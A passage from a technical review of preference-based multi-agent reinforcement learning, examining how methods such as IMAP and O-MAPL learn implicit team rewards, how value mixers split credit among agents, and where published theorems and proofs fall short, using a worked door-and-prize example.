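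With discounting and a final value of zero, the freedom is easy to describe. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and add it to $V(s)$ and to the Q-values of all actions in that state. The advantages stay the same and $V$ is still the log-sum-exp of $Q$, so the extreme-V loss has no objection. But the reward becomes

$$R'(s, \mathbf{a}) = R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')]$$

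*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this potential shaping. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end and the same in all starting states, every trajectory's return shifts by the same amount, so no comparison changes even though the reward can move freely between steps.

The three rewards below for the door team differ only in the $\Phi$ of the open room. The team gets no reward if it leaves the door shut.

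| | Opening the door | Collecting the prize | Doing nothing in the open room |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Early | 0.99 | 0 | −1 |
| Perverse | −100 | 102.01 | 101.01 |

All three rewards give a return of 0.99 for opening and collecting, and 0 for everything else, so no number of comparisons between complete episodes can distinguish them. But MAPPO would learn very differently from each. Suppose the critic still outputs zero everywhere and $\lambda = 0.95$. For an episode in which the team opens the door and collects the prize, the estimated advantage of opening is 0.94 with the end-only reward and 0.99 with the early one. With the perverse reward it is $-100 + 0.9405 \times 102.01$, or about −4, while leaving the door shut scores 0, so the team would begin by learning not to open the door. For an episode in which the team opens the door and then does nothing, the estimated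 advantage of opening is 0 with the end-only reward and 0.05 with the early one.

O-MAPL largely avoids this problem because it never trains a policy on the implicit reward. Instead, it imitates the actions in its data, weighting them by $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. This weight depends only on the advantage, so $\Phi$ cancels. IMAP, however, calculates the rewards and passes them to MAPPO, so their placement within the episode matters a great deal.

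### What IMAP's guarantee covers

Bui and colleagues offer two results in support of IMAP's learned reward. They define a class of reward functions under which every trajectory's return equals its true return plus the same constant $c$. They state in Proposition 4.1 that every reward in this class has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and in Theorem 4.2 that the implicit reward converges to this class as the number of comparisons grows.

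The proposition is correct. The expected return of a policy is an average over trajectories, so it also rises by $c$, and all policies keep their ranking. But the class is very broad. It contains all three rewards for the door team, including the perverse one, and the original StarCraft reward of +1 or −1 at the end of the battle, for which $c = 0$. MAPPO trained on that StarCraft reward won no games on the three Protoss maps, where IMAP with rule-based labels won between 23 and 44 per cent. Both rewards are compatible with the theorem, so it can't explain why one worked and the other didn't.

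Skalse and colleagues point out that even infinite data can leave a reward ambiguous, and that whether the ambiguity does any harm depends on what the reward is for. If somebody could calculate the optimal policy exactly, any reward in the class would do. But a team that has to find a good policy in a limited number of episodes needs a reward that helps it early on, and the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

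The conditions of Theorem 4.2 are also far from how IMAP works. The theorem assumes a Bradley-Terry judge, whereas IMAP's error-free rule fixes only an order. In StarCraft, with ties left out, the labels only rank each win above each loss and don't establish that all wins are equally good. A learned reward that gives a return of 10 for quick wins, 1 for slow wins and 0 for losses would agree with every label. But a team that wins quickly half the time and otherwise loses would average 5, while a team that always wins slowly would average 1. The learned reward would rank the team that loses half its games higher, which contradicts the conclusion of Proposition 4.1. Counting ties as half-preferences would help by pulling all wins towards the same return.

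Another problem is that the likelihood has no maximum when the labels contain no mistakes. If the learned returns already put every pair in the right order, doubling all the rewards always improves the fit, so the rewards can grow without limit. For example, a gap of 2 between the returns gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997.

The theorem also requires every possible pair of trajectories to appear many times in the data. Ten agents with ten actions each over fifty steps have $10^{500}$ possible action sequences, even without counting random outcomes. The theorem also assumes a model flexible enough to represent the right reward, whereas IMAP builds the team's Q-value from a weighted sum of one value per agent. Finally, the proof covers only the likelihood, but IMAP maximises the likelihood plus a regulariser, and the regulariser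 has a large effect on the learned reward.

### What spreads the reward over time

The regulariser is a function $\phi$ that the algorithm applies to the implicit reward at each step and adds to the objective:

$$\sum_{(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)} \ln P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \sum_{(s, \mathbf{a})} \phi\big(R(s, \mathbf{a})\big)$$

The IMAP paper says only that $\phi$ is concave. For O-MAPL, Bui and colleagues use

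$$\phi(x) = x - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

to keep the rewards from growing without limit. The function peaks at a reward of 1, where it is worth 0.5.

The regulariser also favours spreading reward evenly across steps. Suppose a four-step trajectory needs a total reward of 4 to fit the comparisons. A reward of 1 at each step adds $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ to the objective, while a reward of 4 at the last step and 0 at the others adds $0 + 0 + 0 + (4 - 8) = -4$. Without discounting, the likelihood is the same in both cases, so the even spread gives a higher objective. This holds for any total, because the sum of $x$ doesn't depend on how the reward is divided and the sum of $x^2$ is smallest when all the parts are equal.

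The door team shows what this does when different episodes share the same steps. Suppose we start from the end-only reward, and the team collects the prize in half of the episodes in which it opens the door and does nothing in the other half. The reward with the smallest sum of squares that leaves every return unchanged gives about 0.25 for opening, 0.75 for collecting and −0.25 for doing nothing in the open room. Opening the door now earns a reward immediately, even if the team then fails to collect the prize. Opening should earn 0.495, since a room where the team succeeds half the time has a value of 0.5, but 0.25 has the right sign and is far more useful than 0 to a team that is just starting to learn.

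An even spread can also reward steps where nobody did anything useful. If the team had to walk down a long corridor between the door and the prize, the regulariser would give every step of the walk a share of the reward, although the agents had no decision to make. Such a dense reward can speed up learning without showing which steps mattered.

Hejna and Sadigh use a plain squared penalty, which pulls rewards towards 0. They found it essential with a single agent, as the scores on four tasks show.

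| Task | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 73.57 | 10.41 |
| Walking robot | 59.92 | 4.85 |
| Lifting a cube | 87.20 | 52.60 |
| Moving a can | 57.60 | 13.80 |

Their explanation is that comparisons between equally long trajectories don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, so the rewards can keep rising and the Q-values explode. They didn't test whether the penalty also helped by spreading the reward.

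O-MAPL's regulariser pulls rewards towards 1 instead. Where the comparisons provide little information about a step, its reward will tend to be positive, and longer episodes will accumulate more of this reward. In a StarCraft battle, where the team's choices affect how long the fight lasts, this could reward stalling. Comparisons between short and long battles can correct the bias, but only if the data contains enough of them.

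The regulariser also compresses the differences between returns. Suppose a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly compares two one-step trajectories an unlimited number of times. If the algorithm applies O-MAPL's $\phi$ once to each step for every comparison, as the objective in IMAP's appendix does, a true gap of 1 becomes a learned gap of 0.31, and a true gap of 5 becomes 0.67. More data doesn't help, because the regulariser grows with the number of comparisons. The learned returns in this example keep their order but not the proportions between their gaps, so the result is outside the class in Theorem 4.2 even when the judge meets the theorem's assumptions.

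Two other effects spread the reward across steps, and both also apply to an explicit reward network. First, each preference updates the rewards of all the steps in a trajectory at once, so a network whose rewards start near zero doesn't begin by putting everything at the end. Second, a network tends to generalise, giving similar rewards in similar situations. If battles with few enemies left usually end in victory, it may reward attacks that lead there long before the last enemy is defeated. Neither effect is reliable, because a large enough network could learn to recognise the final step and put the whole reward there. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty along the time axis to make an explicit reward more uniform.

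Comparing fragments from the middle of episodes would settle part of the question. The values of intermediate states drop out of a comparison only because both trajectories run from a common start to the end. With fragments, the first and last terms of the formula would no longer cancel, so the labels would carry information about which states are promising. Hejna and Sadigh train on fragments, typically 50 or 100 steps long, but a judge who sees only the final result can't provide such labels.

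### Whether fitting Q works better in practice

The cleanest comparison comes from single-agent experiments. Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL against their own explicit reward network on eight robot datasets with human preferences, using the same algorithm to learn the policy. They count IPL as equal or better on six of the eight. The averages alone favour IPL less, with the explicit reward ahead on six datasets, although on four of those by less than 3 points. Over all eight, IPL averaged 79.2 and the explicit reward 83.7. IPL varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2, and needed about 20 per cent fewer parameters. In a second experiment, with five tasks and four amounts of scripted preference data, IPL had the higher average in 11 of 20 cases, which is about what one would expect if the two methods search the same set of rewards.

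The gap is larger with teams. Bui and colleagues tested a version of IMAP that gives all agents the same advantage, as SL-MAPPO does, so the two differ mostly in the reward. On the 10-against-10 maps, this version won 36.2 per cent of games as Terran and 26.2 per cent as Zerg, while SL-MAPPO won 28.2 and 21.0 per cent.

The two systems differ in at least two ways besides the Q-function, and either could explain the gap. SL-MAPPO's loss, as Bui and colleagues write it, has no regulariser, and its reward network isn't built from one value per agent. I think the regulariser is the more likely cause, given how badly IPL itself does without one, but nobody has tested this by adding the same regulariser to SL-MAPPO.

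## Splitting the team's reward among the agents

The implicit reward is for the whole team, and computing it requires a Q-value for the team's joint action. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have $10^5 = 100{,}000$ joint actions in every state. In the largest Protoss battle that Bui and colleagues used for O-MAPL, 20 units choose from 29 actions each, which makes about $2 \times 10^{29}$ joint actions. The 2,000 pairs of episodes for that battle contain at most 800,000 steps, so they can include only a tiny fraction of those joint actions.

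A network can take the joint action as an input and generalise, so it doesn't need a separate output for each joint action. But the learner would still have to search 100,000 combinations to find the best one, and the agents couldn't use the result, because each has to act without knowing its teammates' choices.

Value decomposition gives each agent a small Q-function and combines these into a value for the team. Five agents with ten actions each then need 50 Q-values per state instead of 100,000. According to *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), the appeal is that training can optimise each agent's Q-function independently while it still contributes to the team's target. Whether this holds depends on the formula that combines the Q-functions.

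A cruder option is to run inverse preference learning separately for each agent, using the preference labels given to the whole team. Each agent's Q-function must then account for the team's whole result, with teammates treated as part of the environment. In the O-MAPL experiments, summing the agents' local values beat this approach on all 19 StarCraft maps.

### One weighted sum for Q and V

O-MAPL and IMAP both combine the local values with a linear mixer:

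$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i w_i\, q_i(o_i, a_i) + w, \qquad V_{\text{tot}}(s) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(o_i) + w$$

Here $q_i$ and $v_i$ are agent $i$'s local Q-function and V-function, which depend only on what that agent observes and does. The mixing weights $w_i$ and the offset $w$ are the same in both sums. Training fits them to the comparisons, together with the local Q-functions. An older method, value-decomposition networks (VDN), sets every weight to 1.

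If all the weights are positive, raising any agent's local Q-value also raises the team's Q-value. The best joint action then consists of each agent's own best action, so five agents can find it by each checking their own ten actions.

### Each agent's share of the reward

The implicit reward is the team's Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state. Substituting the two sums gives

$$R = \sum_i w_i q_i + w - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i v_i(o_i') + w\Big] = \sum_i w_i \big(q_i - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v_i(o_i')]\big) + (1-\gamma)w$$

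where $o_i'$ is the agent's next observation. The expression in brackets has the same form as the team's implicit reward, but with the agent's own functions. IMAP uses it as the local reward:

$$r_i = q_i(o_i, a_i) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v_i(o_i')], \qquad R = \sum_i w_i r_i + (1-\gamma)w$$

Suppose agent 1 opens the door while agent 2 waits. The values below are invented, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and an offset of $w = 0.1$.

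| | Agent 1 (opens) | Agent 2 (waits) | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 2 | 1 | – |
| Q-value | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Value of what comes next | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reward | 0.402 | 0.005 | 0.81 |

The team's reward is $1.8 - 0.99 \times 1.0 = 0.81$. The local rewards also give $2 \times 0.402 + 1 \times 0.005 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.81$. Nearly all of this reward goes to the agent that opened the door, as it should.

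But the comparisons don't determine this split. If we add 1 to agent 1's local V-function everywhere and subtract 2 from agent 2's, the weighted changes are $+2$ and $-2$, so the team's V-function stays the same, and so do its rewards and the fit to every comparison. Agent 1's reward for opening the door becomes $0.402 - 0.99 = -0.588$, and agent 2's reward for waiting becomes $0.005 + 1.98 = 1.985$. The shift is the same for all of an agent's actions, so the local rewards can still show which of its own actions are better, but not whether one agent contributed more than another.

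Bui and colleagues also define IMAP's local reward as if an agent's next observation depended only on its own observation and action. But what agent 2 sees next also depends on whether agent 1 opens the door. IMAP's pseudocode uses the next observation that actually occurred, which keeps the sum exact but makes an agent's reward depend on what its teammate does. Agent 2's Q-value for waiting is 0.5 either way, because it can't know what agent 1 is about to do. If the door opens, agent 2's next value is 0.5 and its reward is 0.005. If the door stays shut, its next value is 0 and its reward is 0.5. Agent 2 thus earns more for waiting when agent 1 fails to open the door. When IMAP computes advantages, it adds the change in the team critic's value, which can offset some of this.

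The identity also requires the weights to stay the same between steps. Suppose agent 2's weight rises from 1 to 2 once the door is open. The next state is then worth $2 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.5$, and the team's reward drops to $1.8 - 0.99 \times 1.5 = 0.315$. The sum of the local rewards under the original weights is still 0.81.

### A temperature for each agent

The team's V-function has to be the log-sum-exp of its Q-function, the smoothed maximum from the previous section. With a linear mixer, this calculation splits into one part per agent. Assume that the agents in the reference policy $\mu$ choose independently in any given state, so that $\mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$ is the product of the agents' own probabilities $\mu_i(a_i \mid o_i)$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the sum over joint actions factorises:

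$$\beta \log \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a})/\beta} = w + \sum_i \beta \log \sum_{a_i} \mu_i(a_i \mid o_i)\, e^{w_i q_i(o_i, a_i)/\beta}$$

This matches the formula for $V_{\text{tot}}$ if each local V-function is

$$v_i(o_i) = \frac{\beta}{w_i} \log \sum_{a_i} \mu_i(a_i \mid o_i)\, e^{q_i(o_i, a_i)/(\beta/w_i)}$$

Each $v_i$ is an ordinary soft value with its own temperature, $\beta/w_i$ instead of $\beta$. This is also a good reason to use the same weights for Q and V. The best joint policy splits in the same way:

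$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_i \mu_i(a_i \mid o_i)\, e^{w_i (q_i(o_i, a_i) - v_i(o_i))/\beta}$$

Each factor is a valid policy for one agent, and the agent can follow it using only its own observation.

Consider an example with two agents, $\beta = 1$, no offset, and weights of 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. Each agent has a good action with a local Q-value of 1 and a bad one with a local Q-value of 0, and the reference policy picks both equally often. The four joint actions are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the team's value is $\log\big((e^3 + e^2 + e + 1)/4\big) = 2.05$. The agents' individual values are 0.717 and 0.620, and their weighted sum, $2 \times 0.717 + 0.620$, is also 2.05. Agent 1 has a temperature of 0.5 and picks its good action 88 per cent of the time, while agent 2 has a temperature of 1 and picks its good action 73 per cent of the time. The product of these probabilities,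 64 per cent, is the probability that the joint policy assigns to the best joint action.

A high weight doesn't necessarily mean an agent is important, because the team's Q-value and the agent's policy depend only on the product of $w_i$ and $q_i$. Doubling $w_i$ and halving $q_i$ changes neither. In the example, agent 1 would behave the same way with a weight of 4 and a gap of 0.5 between its Q-values.

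The separation suggests a partial remedy for the arbitrary split between agents. Where actions are discrete, the learner could calculate each $v_i$ directly from that agent's Q-values, using ten terms per agent if each has ten actions. The V-functions could then shift in opposite directions only if the Q-functions changed too. A constant shift in an agent's Q-function would carry over to its V-function, but only $1 - \gamma$ of it, or 1 per cent when $\gamma = 0.99$, would reach the local reward. O-MAPL and IMAP instead apply the extreme-V loss to the team's totals, which lets the individual V-functions drift in opposite directions. The direct calculation would need the reference probabilities $\mu_i$, which the learner would have to estimate from stored data in O-MAPL but could take from the actors in IMAP.

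### Why the weights must be positive

The algebra works for any weight except zero, but a negative weight reverses what the local values mean. If $w_2 = -1$, a high $q_2$ lowers the team's value, agent 2 has a negative temperature, and its $v_2$ is a smoothed minimum. The joint policy is still correct, because it favours actions with a low $q_2$. But an algorithm that trains agent 2 to earn a high local reward will train it to hurt the team. If an agent's weight is zero, its local values don't affect the total, so the comparisons provide no information about them.

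Bui and colleagues specify non-negative weights for O-MAPL. Hypernetworks, which output the parameters of another network, produce these weights from the team's observations. A weight can be zero without causing a problem because O-MAPL never calculates local rewards.

IMAP is more exposed to near-zero or negative weights because it trains each actor on local rewards and divides by $w_i$ to compute the local advantage. A weight close to zero would make the advantage explode, and a negative one would train the actor in the wrong direction. The paper states no constraint on the sign of the weights, though the code may well contain one. An implementer can easily add one by learning an unrestricted number $x_i$ and setting $w_i = \log(1 + e^{x_i}) + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the weight away from zero.

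O-MAPL's hypernetworks create another discrepancy, because the theory treats the weights as constants but the algorithm varies them with the situation. In Bui and colleagues' formulation, the networks that produce the weights and offset for Q also take the joint action as an input. An offset that depends on the joint action could represent any team Q-function by itself, without any contribution from the local functions. The mixer is still linear in the local values, but $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is no longer a sum of separate contributions, and its log-sum-exp no longer separates by agent. For a true decomposition, the weights and offset should depend on the state at most. The IMAP paper writes them as constants, which its reward identity requires.

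### What O-MAPL's theorems guarantee

O-MAPL's first theoretical result is that, with a linear mixer, the preference objective is concave in the local Q-values and also concave in the mixing weights, while the extreme-V loss is convex in the local V-values. Concavity makes the preference objective easier to optimise because every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum.

The implicit reward is linear in the local Q-values, and both the log-probability of a recorded choice and the regulariser are concave in the rewards. A concave function of a linear function is concave, so both terms are concave in the local Q-values. The same argument applies to the weights when the Q-values are fixed.

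O-MAPL updates the agents' local scores and the weights that combine them together, and the objective isn't jointly concave in the two. For example, suppose one agent with weight $w$ takes one step in each of two attempts, and its local score for the winner exceeds its score for the loser by $d$. The probability of the recorded choice depends on the product $w \times d$.

| Weight $w$ | Difference $d$ | Product | Probability of the recorded choice |
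|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2.125 | −2.125 | −4.52 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | −4 | −1 | 0.27 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two, and its fit is far worse than either. A concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends. Bui and colleagues say that the result guarantees unique convergence in theory, but this claim is too strong even for fixed weights, because raising one agent's Q-values and lowering another's can leave the total unchanged. Real Q-values also come from neural networks, whose outputs aren't linear in their parameters. The theorem does establish that a linear mixer doesn't itself add false peaks when the learner adjusts one set of values at a time.

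A two-layer mixer, which passes weighted sums through a non-linear function and then combines them again, loses this guarantee. In the appendix, Bui and colleagues give a counterexample with one agent and a mixer that leaves positive values unchanged but turns a negative value $v$ into $e^v - 1$, so the team's value never falls below −1. With $\beta = 1$ and a team Q-value of 0, $v$ should also be 0. At $v = -5$, the slope of the extreme-V loss is about −147 with a linear mixer of weight 1 but only −0.011 with the non-linear one. Training with the non-linear mixer would correct the error very slowly because the slope is so small. The linear mixer's large slope can cause instability unless the implementer limits it.

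The second main result, global-local consistency, concerns O-MAPL's weighted imitation of its data. Each agent solves its own version of the problem:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) - V_{\text{tot}}(s))/\beta}\, \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\Big]$$

All agents share the same weight at a given step, so an agent imitates its own action more strongly when the joint action was good for the team. According to the theorem, if every agent solves its own problem, the product of their policies also solves the team's version of the problem. This follows because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the team's objective splits into one term per agent. The result holds for any mixer, including a two-layer one.

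The guarantee covers only policies in which the agents choose independently. Suppose the data contains good attempts in which both agents went left and equally many in which both went right. Each agent will learn to pick a side at random, so they will end up on different sides half the time. No pair of independent policies fits this data better, so the result is optimal in the theorem's sense.

Bui and colleagues also derive a formula for each agent's policy under a linear mixer. It contains a correction factor that, they argue, depends on the other agents' value functions and so supports credit assignment. But the part that involves the other agents appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels. What remains is

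$$\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) = \frac{\mu_i(a_i \mid o_i)\, e^{w_i q_i(o_i, a_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{a_i'} \mu_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, e^{w_i q_i(o_i, a_i')/\beta}}$$

This is the same policy as in the previous section on temperatures, and it depends only on the agent's own Q-function and weight. Teammates influence it during training through the values the learner fits to the comparisons, but the formula adds no further credit assignment. The cancellation also makes a related proposition trivial. That proposition expresses each local V-function as a log-sum-exp plus a correction, but with the factor written out, the equation reduces to $v_i = v_i$, which holds for any V-function.

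### Attention across agents and time

A linear mixer with constant weights gives an agent's local value the same weight in every situation. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more flexible model, MAPT. It uses a cascade of Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to capture how the team's steps and agents depend on one another.

Transformers rely on attention. To process each item in a set, the network scores how relevant every item is to it, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to combine information from the items. With two items and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network recalculates the scores for every input, so the weights change with the situation. MAPT applies attention across agents and across time to learn a reward function from preferences between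 whole attempts.

For the door team, such a model can in principle assign a different value to agent 2's waiting depending on whether agent 1 is opening the door. A sum of local values can't do this, because agent 2's term depends only on what agent 2 sees and does. Attention across time can likewise distinguish a decisive step from the steps of a long walk down a corridor.

MAPT is partly a response to rewards that are too uniform, the opposite of the problem that Zhang and colleagues' smoothing penalty addresses. Evenly spread rewards can help a team early in training, but rewards that differ more sharply between steps are more useful for identifying which steps mattered, provided the model has found the right ones.

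Zhu and colleagues report large improvements on cooperative tasks and a learned reward that closely resembles one designed by experts. This resemblance is more direct evidence about the reward than a win rate is. But if the experts' reward is a single number for the team, matching it doesn't show whether the learned reward is divided correctly among the agents, since many divisions add up to the same total. Attention weights show which inputs the network used to predict the verdict, but they don't measure contribution either, because an agent can be a good predictor of victory without having caused it.

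MAPT learns an explicit reward, so it doesn't need a log-sum-exp that separates by agent, but it also can't derive policies directly from Q-values.

### Choosing a mixer

The choice of mixer depends first on what the rest of the system needs. IMAP passes local rewards to its actors, which add up to the team's reward only if the mixer is linear and its weights stay fixed between steps. O-MAPL's policies need only the team's total advantage, so a two-layer mixer would still give valid policies.

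A richer mixer can represent teamwork that a sum can't. If a prize requires both agents to act at once, and $q_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ acts and 0 otherwise, then $\max(0,\ q_1 + q_2 - 1)$ gives the right team value for all four combinations of actions, which no weighted sum can do.

Learned constant weights add very little to VDN. If each agent has its own network, that network can learn $w_i q_i$ directly, since it is a function of the same observation and action as $q_i$. Weights add flexibility when they vary with the situation, as O-MAPL's do. With rule-based labels, O-MAPL's win rate was on average 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the version with all weights set to 1. This is the closest available test of learned weights, but it can't separate the effect of weights that depend on the state from the effect of weights and offsets that depend on the joint action.

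The evidence against two-layer mixers is weaker than the theorems suggest. Bui and colleagues say these mixers often overfit when data is limited, citing their own earlier work on offline learning, but the O-MAPL experiments don't include one. The concern is plausible because a preference label carries at most one bit of information, so 2,000 labels carry at most 2,000 bits, which is very little for fitting complicated interactions among 20 agents. The concern applies less to IMAP, which keeps collecting new episodes.

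For a small, fixed dataset, a linear mixer with positive weights is a sensible starting point. A practitioner who suspects that it misses important interactions can hold out some comparisons, train both a linear mixer and a more expressive one on the rest, and see which predicts the held-out labels better. If the more expressive mixer is clearly more accurate, the team's reward probably depends on combinations of actions that a weighted sum can't capture. If the two are about equally accurate, the linear mixer is preferable because it is easier to train and inspect.

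## How credit among agents goes wrong, and how to detect it

A learned reward can fit every comparison and still train some agents to behave wrongly, because each comparison judges the team as a whole. The team's total reward may look sensible even when one agent's share of it favours the wrong actions. Extra training does not reliably expose this error.

### Splits that the comparisons can't settle

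The constant shifts between agents described earlier are not the only ones that the comparisons leave open. Suppose both agents observe the state $s$, for instance whether the door is open, and let $f(s)$ be any function of it. Training could then arrive at $q_1$ and $q_2$, or just as easily at

$$q_1' = q_1 + \frac{f(s)}{w_1}, \qquad q_2' = q_2 - \frac{f(s)}{w_2}$$

The two changes cancel after weighting, so the team's Q-function, V-function and implicit reward stay the same, as do the likelihood, the regulariser and the extreme-V loss. But agent 1's local reward rises by $f(s)/w_1$, and agent 2's falls by $f(s)/w_2$.

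Unlike a constant shift, a state-dependent shift changes which states the agent tries to reach. In the table, both weights are 1, $f$ is zero unless the door is open, and the team earns 1 for collecting the prize.

| $f$ in the open room | Agent 1 (idle) | Agent 2 (collects) | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, agent 1 loses 1 whenever it is in the open room. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, generalised advantage estimation carries 0.94 of that loss back to the step where agent 1 opened the door. Agent 1 therefore has a strong reason to leave the door shut, although the team's reward is as good as in the first row.

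The data does not favor one $f$ over another, so the outcome depends on arbitrary factors such as the networks' random initialization. A small penalty on the squares of the local rewards would select a single split. This would make the split reproducible, but the split would reflect the penalty rather than evidence about which agent did what.

Agents that always act together are just as hard to separate. Suppose agent 2 waits in every episode where agent 1 opens the door and wanders off in all the others, and only the episodes where the door is opened win. The credit may belong to opening the door, to waiting, or to both.

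*COSAC* (2026), a method for teams whose members act in sequence, encodes each agent's action as a row of zeros with a single one and joins these rows together. It then fits one value per agent and action to the team's numerical reward, using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large values. In the example, opening and waiting have identical columns in the data, so ridge regression gives each about 0.5. The penalty helps with actions that are rare in the data, but it can't make up for missing episodes in which only one agent deviates, such as those where agent 1 opens the door while agent 2 wanders off.

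Before training, a program can count such deviations for each agent. If an agent has almost none, its share of the credit is largely guesswork.

### Rewards that no sum can represent

Suppose two agents each go left or right at the same moment, and the team scores only if they match.

| | Agent 2 left | Agent 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 right | 0 | 1 |

If the team's value is a sum of one term per agent, the two matching entries must add up to the same total as the two mismatched ones, because both totals contain each of the four terms once, but in the table the totals are 2 and 0. When all four combinations are equally common, the least-squares additive fit is 0.5 for every combination, so neither agent gets more credit for left than for right.

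Preferences lead to the same result. A comparison in which left-left beats left-right raises agent 2's value for left, and one in which right-right beats right-left raises its value for right by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. The same happens for agent 1.

While both agents choose at random, zero credit is correct for each, since neither direction improves the odds of matching a random partner. If agent 2 starts to favour left, agent 1 should do the same, but the fitted reward still assigns 0.5 to every combination. A learner with fixed data and a purely additive reward would never learn that matching matters.

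The additive fit changes with the data. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) solves the additive least-squares problem exactly and connects the solution to counterfactual difference rewards, which compare what happened with what would have happened under a default behaviour, in this case the behaviour in the data. If the agents chose independently, an action's fitted value is the average result when the agent took it, apart from a constant. So if agent 2 went left 90 per cent of the time, left is worth 0.9 to agent 1 and right is worth 0.1, and the team will settle on left.

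That is fine as long as both conventions are equally good. If both agents choosing right gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, right would still be worth only $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ to agent 1. The team would keep choosing left and get half the reward it could.

A simple test for this failure needs a simulator that can restart from a given state. The tester picks two agents and two actions for each, runs all four combinations, and calculates

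$$I = R(a_1, a_2) - R(a_1, b_2) - R(b_1, a_2) + R(b_1, b_2)$$

where $R$ is the team's average return after each combination. If the agents' contributions simply add up, $I$ is zero. In the matching game it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so it makes sense to start with those whose tasks bring them close together. A large $I$ means that an additive model of that decision will misjudge at least one combination, however many comparisons it gets.

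### Help that pays off through a teammate

An agent often helps by making a teammate's later action possible. IMAP gives each agent $i$ its own local advantage, $\hat{A}_i$, which it calculates from that agent's local rewards and the changes in the team critic's value. These local advantages can omit most of the credit for this help, even when the local rewards correctly show which agent collected the prize.

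Bui and colleagues support the local advantages with Proposition 5.2, which states that the gradient of the joint policy is a weighted sum of the agents' local gradients. If it held, each agent could improve the team by following its own advantage. But agent 1's part of the joint gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log \pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1)\,\big(w_1 \hat{A}_1 + w_2 \hat{A}_2\big)\Big]$$

and the proof keeps only the term with $\hat{A}_1$. It sets the other term to zero on the grounds that one agent's policy doesn't depend on another agent's parameters. That is true, but the term vanishes only if agent 1's action has no effect on agent 2's expected advantage. When agent 1 opens a door for agent 2, the effect is the whole point of the action.

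The door team shows how much can go missing. The following calculation isn't in the IMAP paper. It applies the published formula under these assumptions:

- Opening the door takes one step, and agent 2 always collects the prize at the next step. If the door stays shut, the team gets nothing.
- Agent 2's local reward for collecting the prize is 1, and all other local rewards are 0.
- Both mixing weights are 1, the offset is 0, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$.
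- The critic is exact, so the open room is worth 1.

At each step, IMAP adds $\frac{\gamma}{w_i}\big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)$ to agent $i$'s local reward, then sums the results over time with the usual decaying weights. The starting state's value is the same whether or not agent 1 opens the door, so it doesn't affect the choice. Opening the door leads to a room with value 1, which adds 0.99 to agent 1's total. One step later agent 2 takes the prize, the episode ends, and the critic's value drops from 1 to 0. IMAP subtracts this drop from agent 1's total, although the reward that caused it goes to agent 2. The subtracted amount is $0.9405 \times 0.99 = 0.931$, which leaves agent 1 with $0.99 - 0.931 = 0.059$.

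The formula also gives every agent the full change in the critic's value, so the weighted sum of the local advantages counts it once per agent. A corrected version divides the critic's term $\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ equally among the agents. The table shows how much each agent's advantage at the first step rises when agent 1 opens the door.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 0.059 | 0.999 | 1.058 |
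| Corrected sum | 0.025 | 0.965 | 0.990 |

Opening the door is worth 0.99 to the team, and the credits in the corrected version add up to exactly that. But agent 2, which was only waiting, gets 0.965, and agent 1, which opened the door, gets 2.5 per cent of the total. The proof drops the 0.965 term.

Agent 1 still has a slight reason to open the door if there is no penalty for doing so. Suppose opening it reduces agent 1's local reward by 0.1, perhaps because an enemy guards the door. The team still gains 0.89, but agent 1's advantage for opening falls to $-0.041$ with the published formula and $-0.075$ with the corrected one, so agent 1 learns to leave the door shut.

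At $\lambda = 0$, the published formula uses only the immediate change in value. Agent 1's advantage is then $0.99 - 0.1 = 0.89$, which equals the team's gain. The advantage becomes negative when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.91. This result depends on an accurate critic. If the critic still outputs zero everywhere, agent 1 gets no credit for the prize at any value of $\lambda$, because its own rewards never include the prize.

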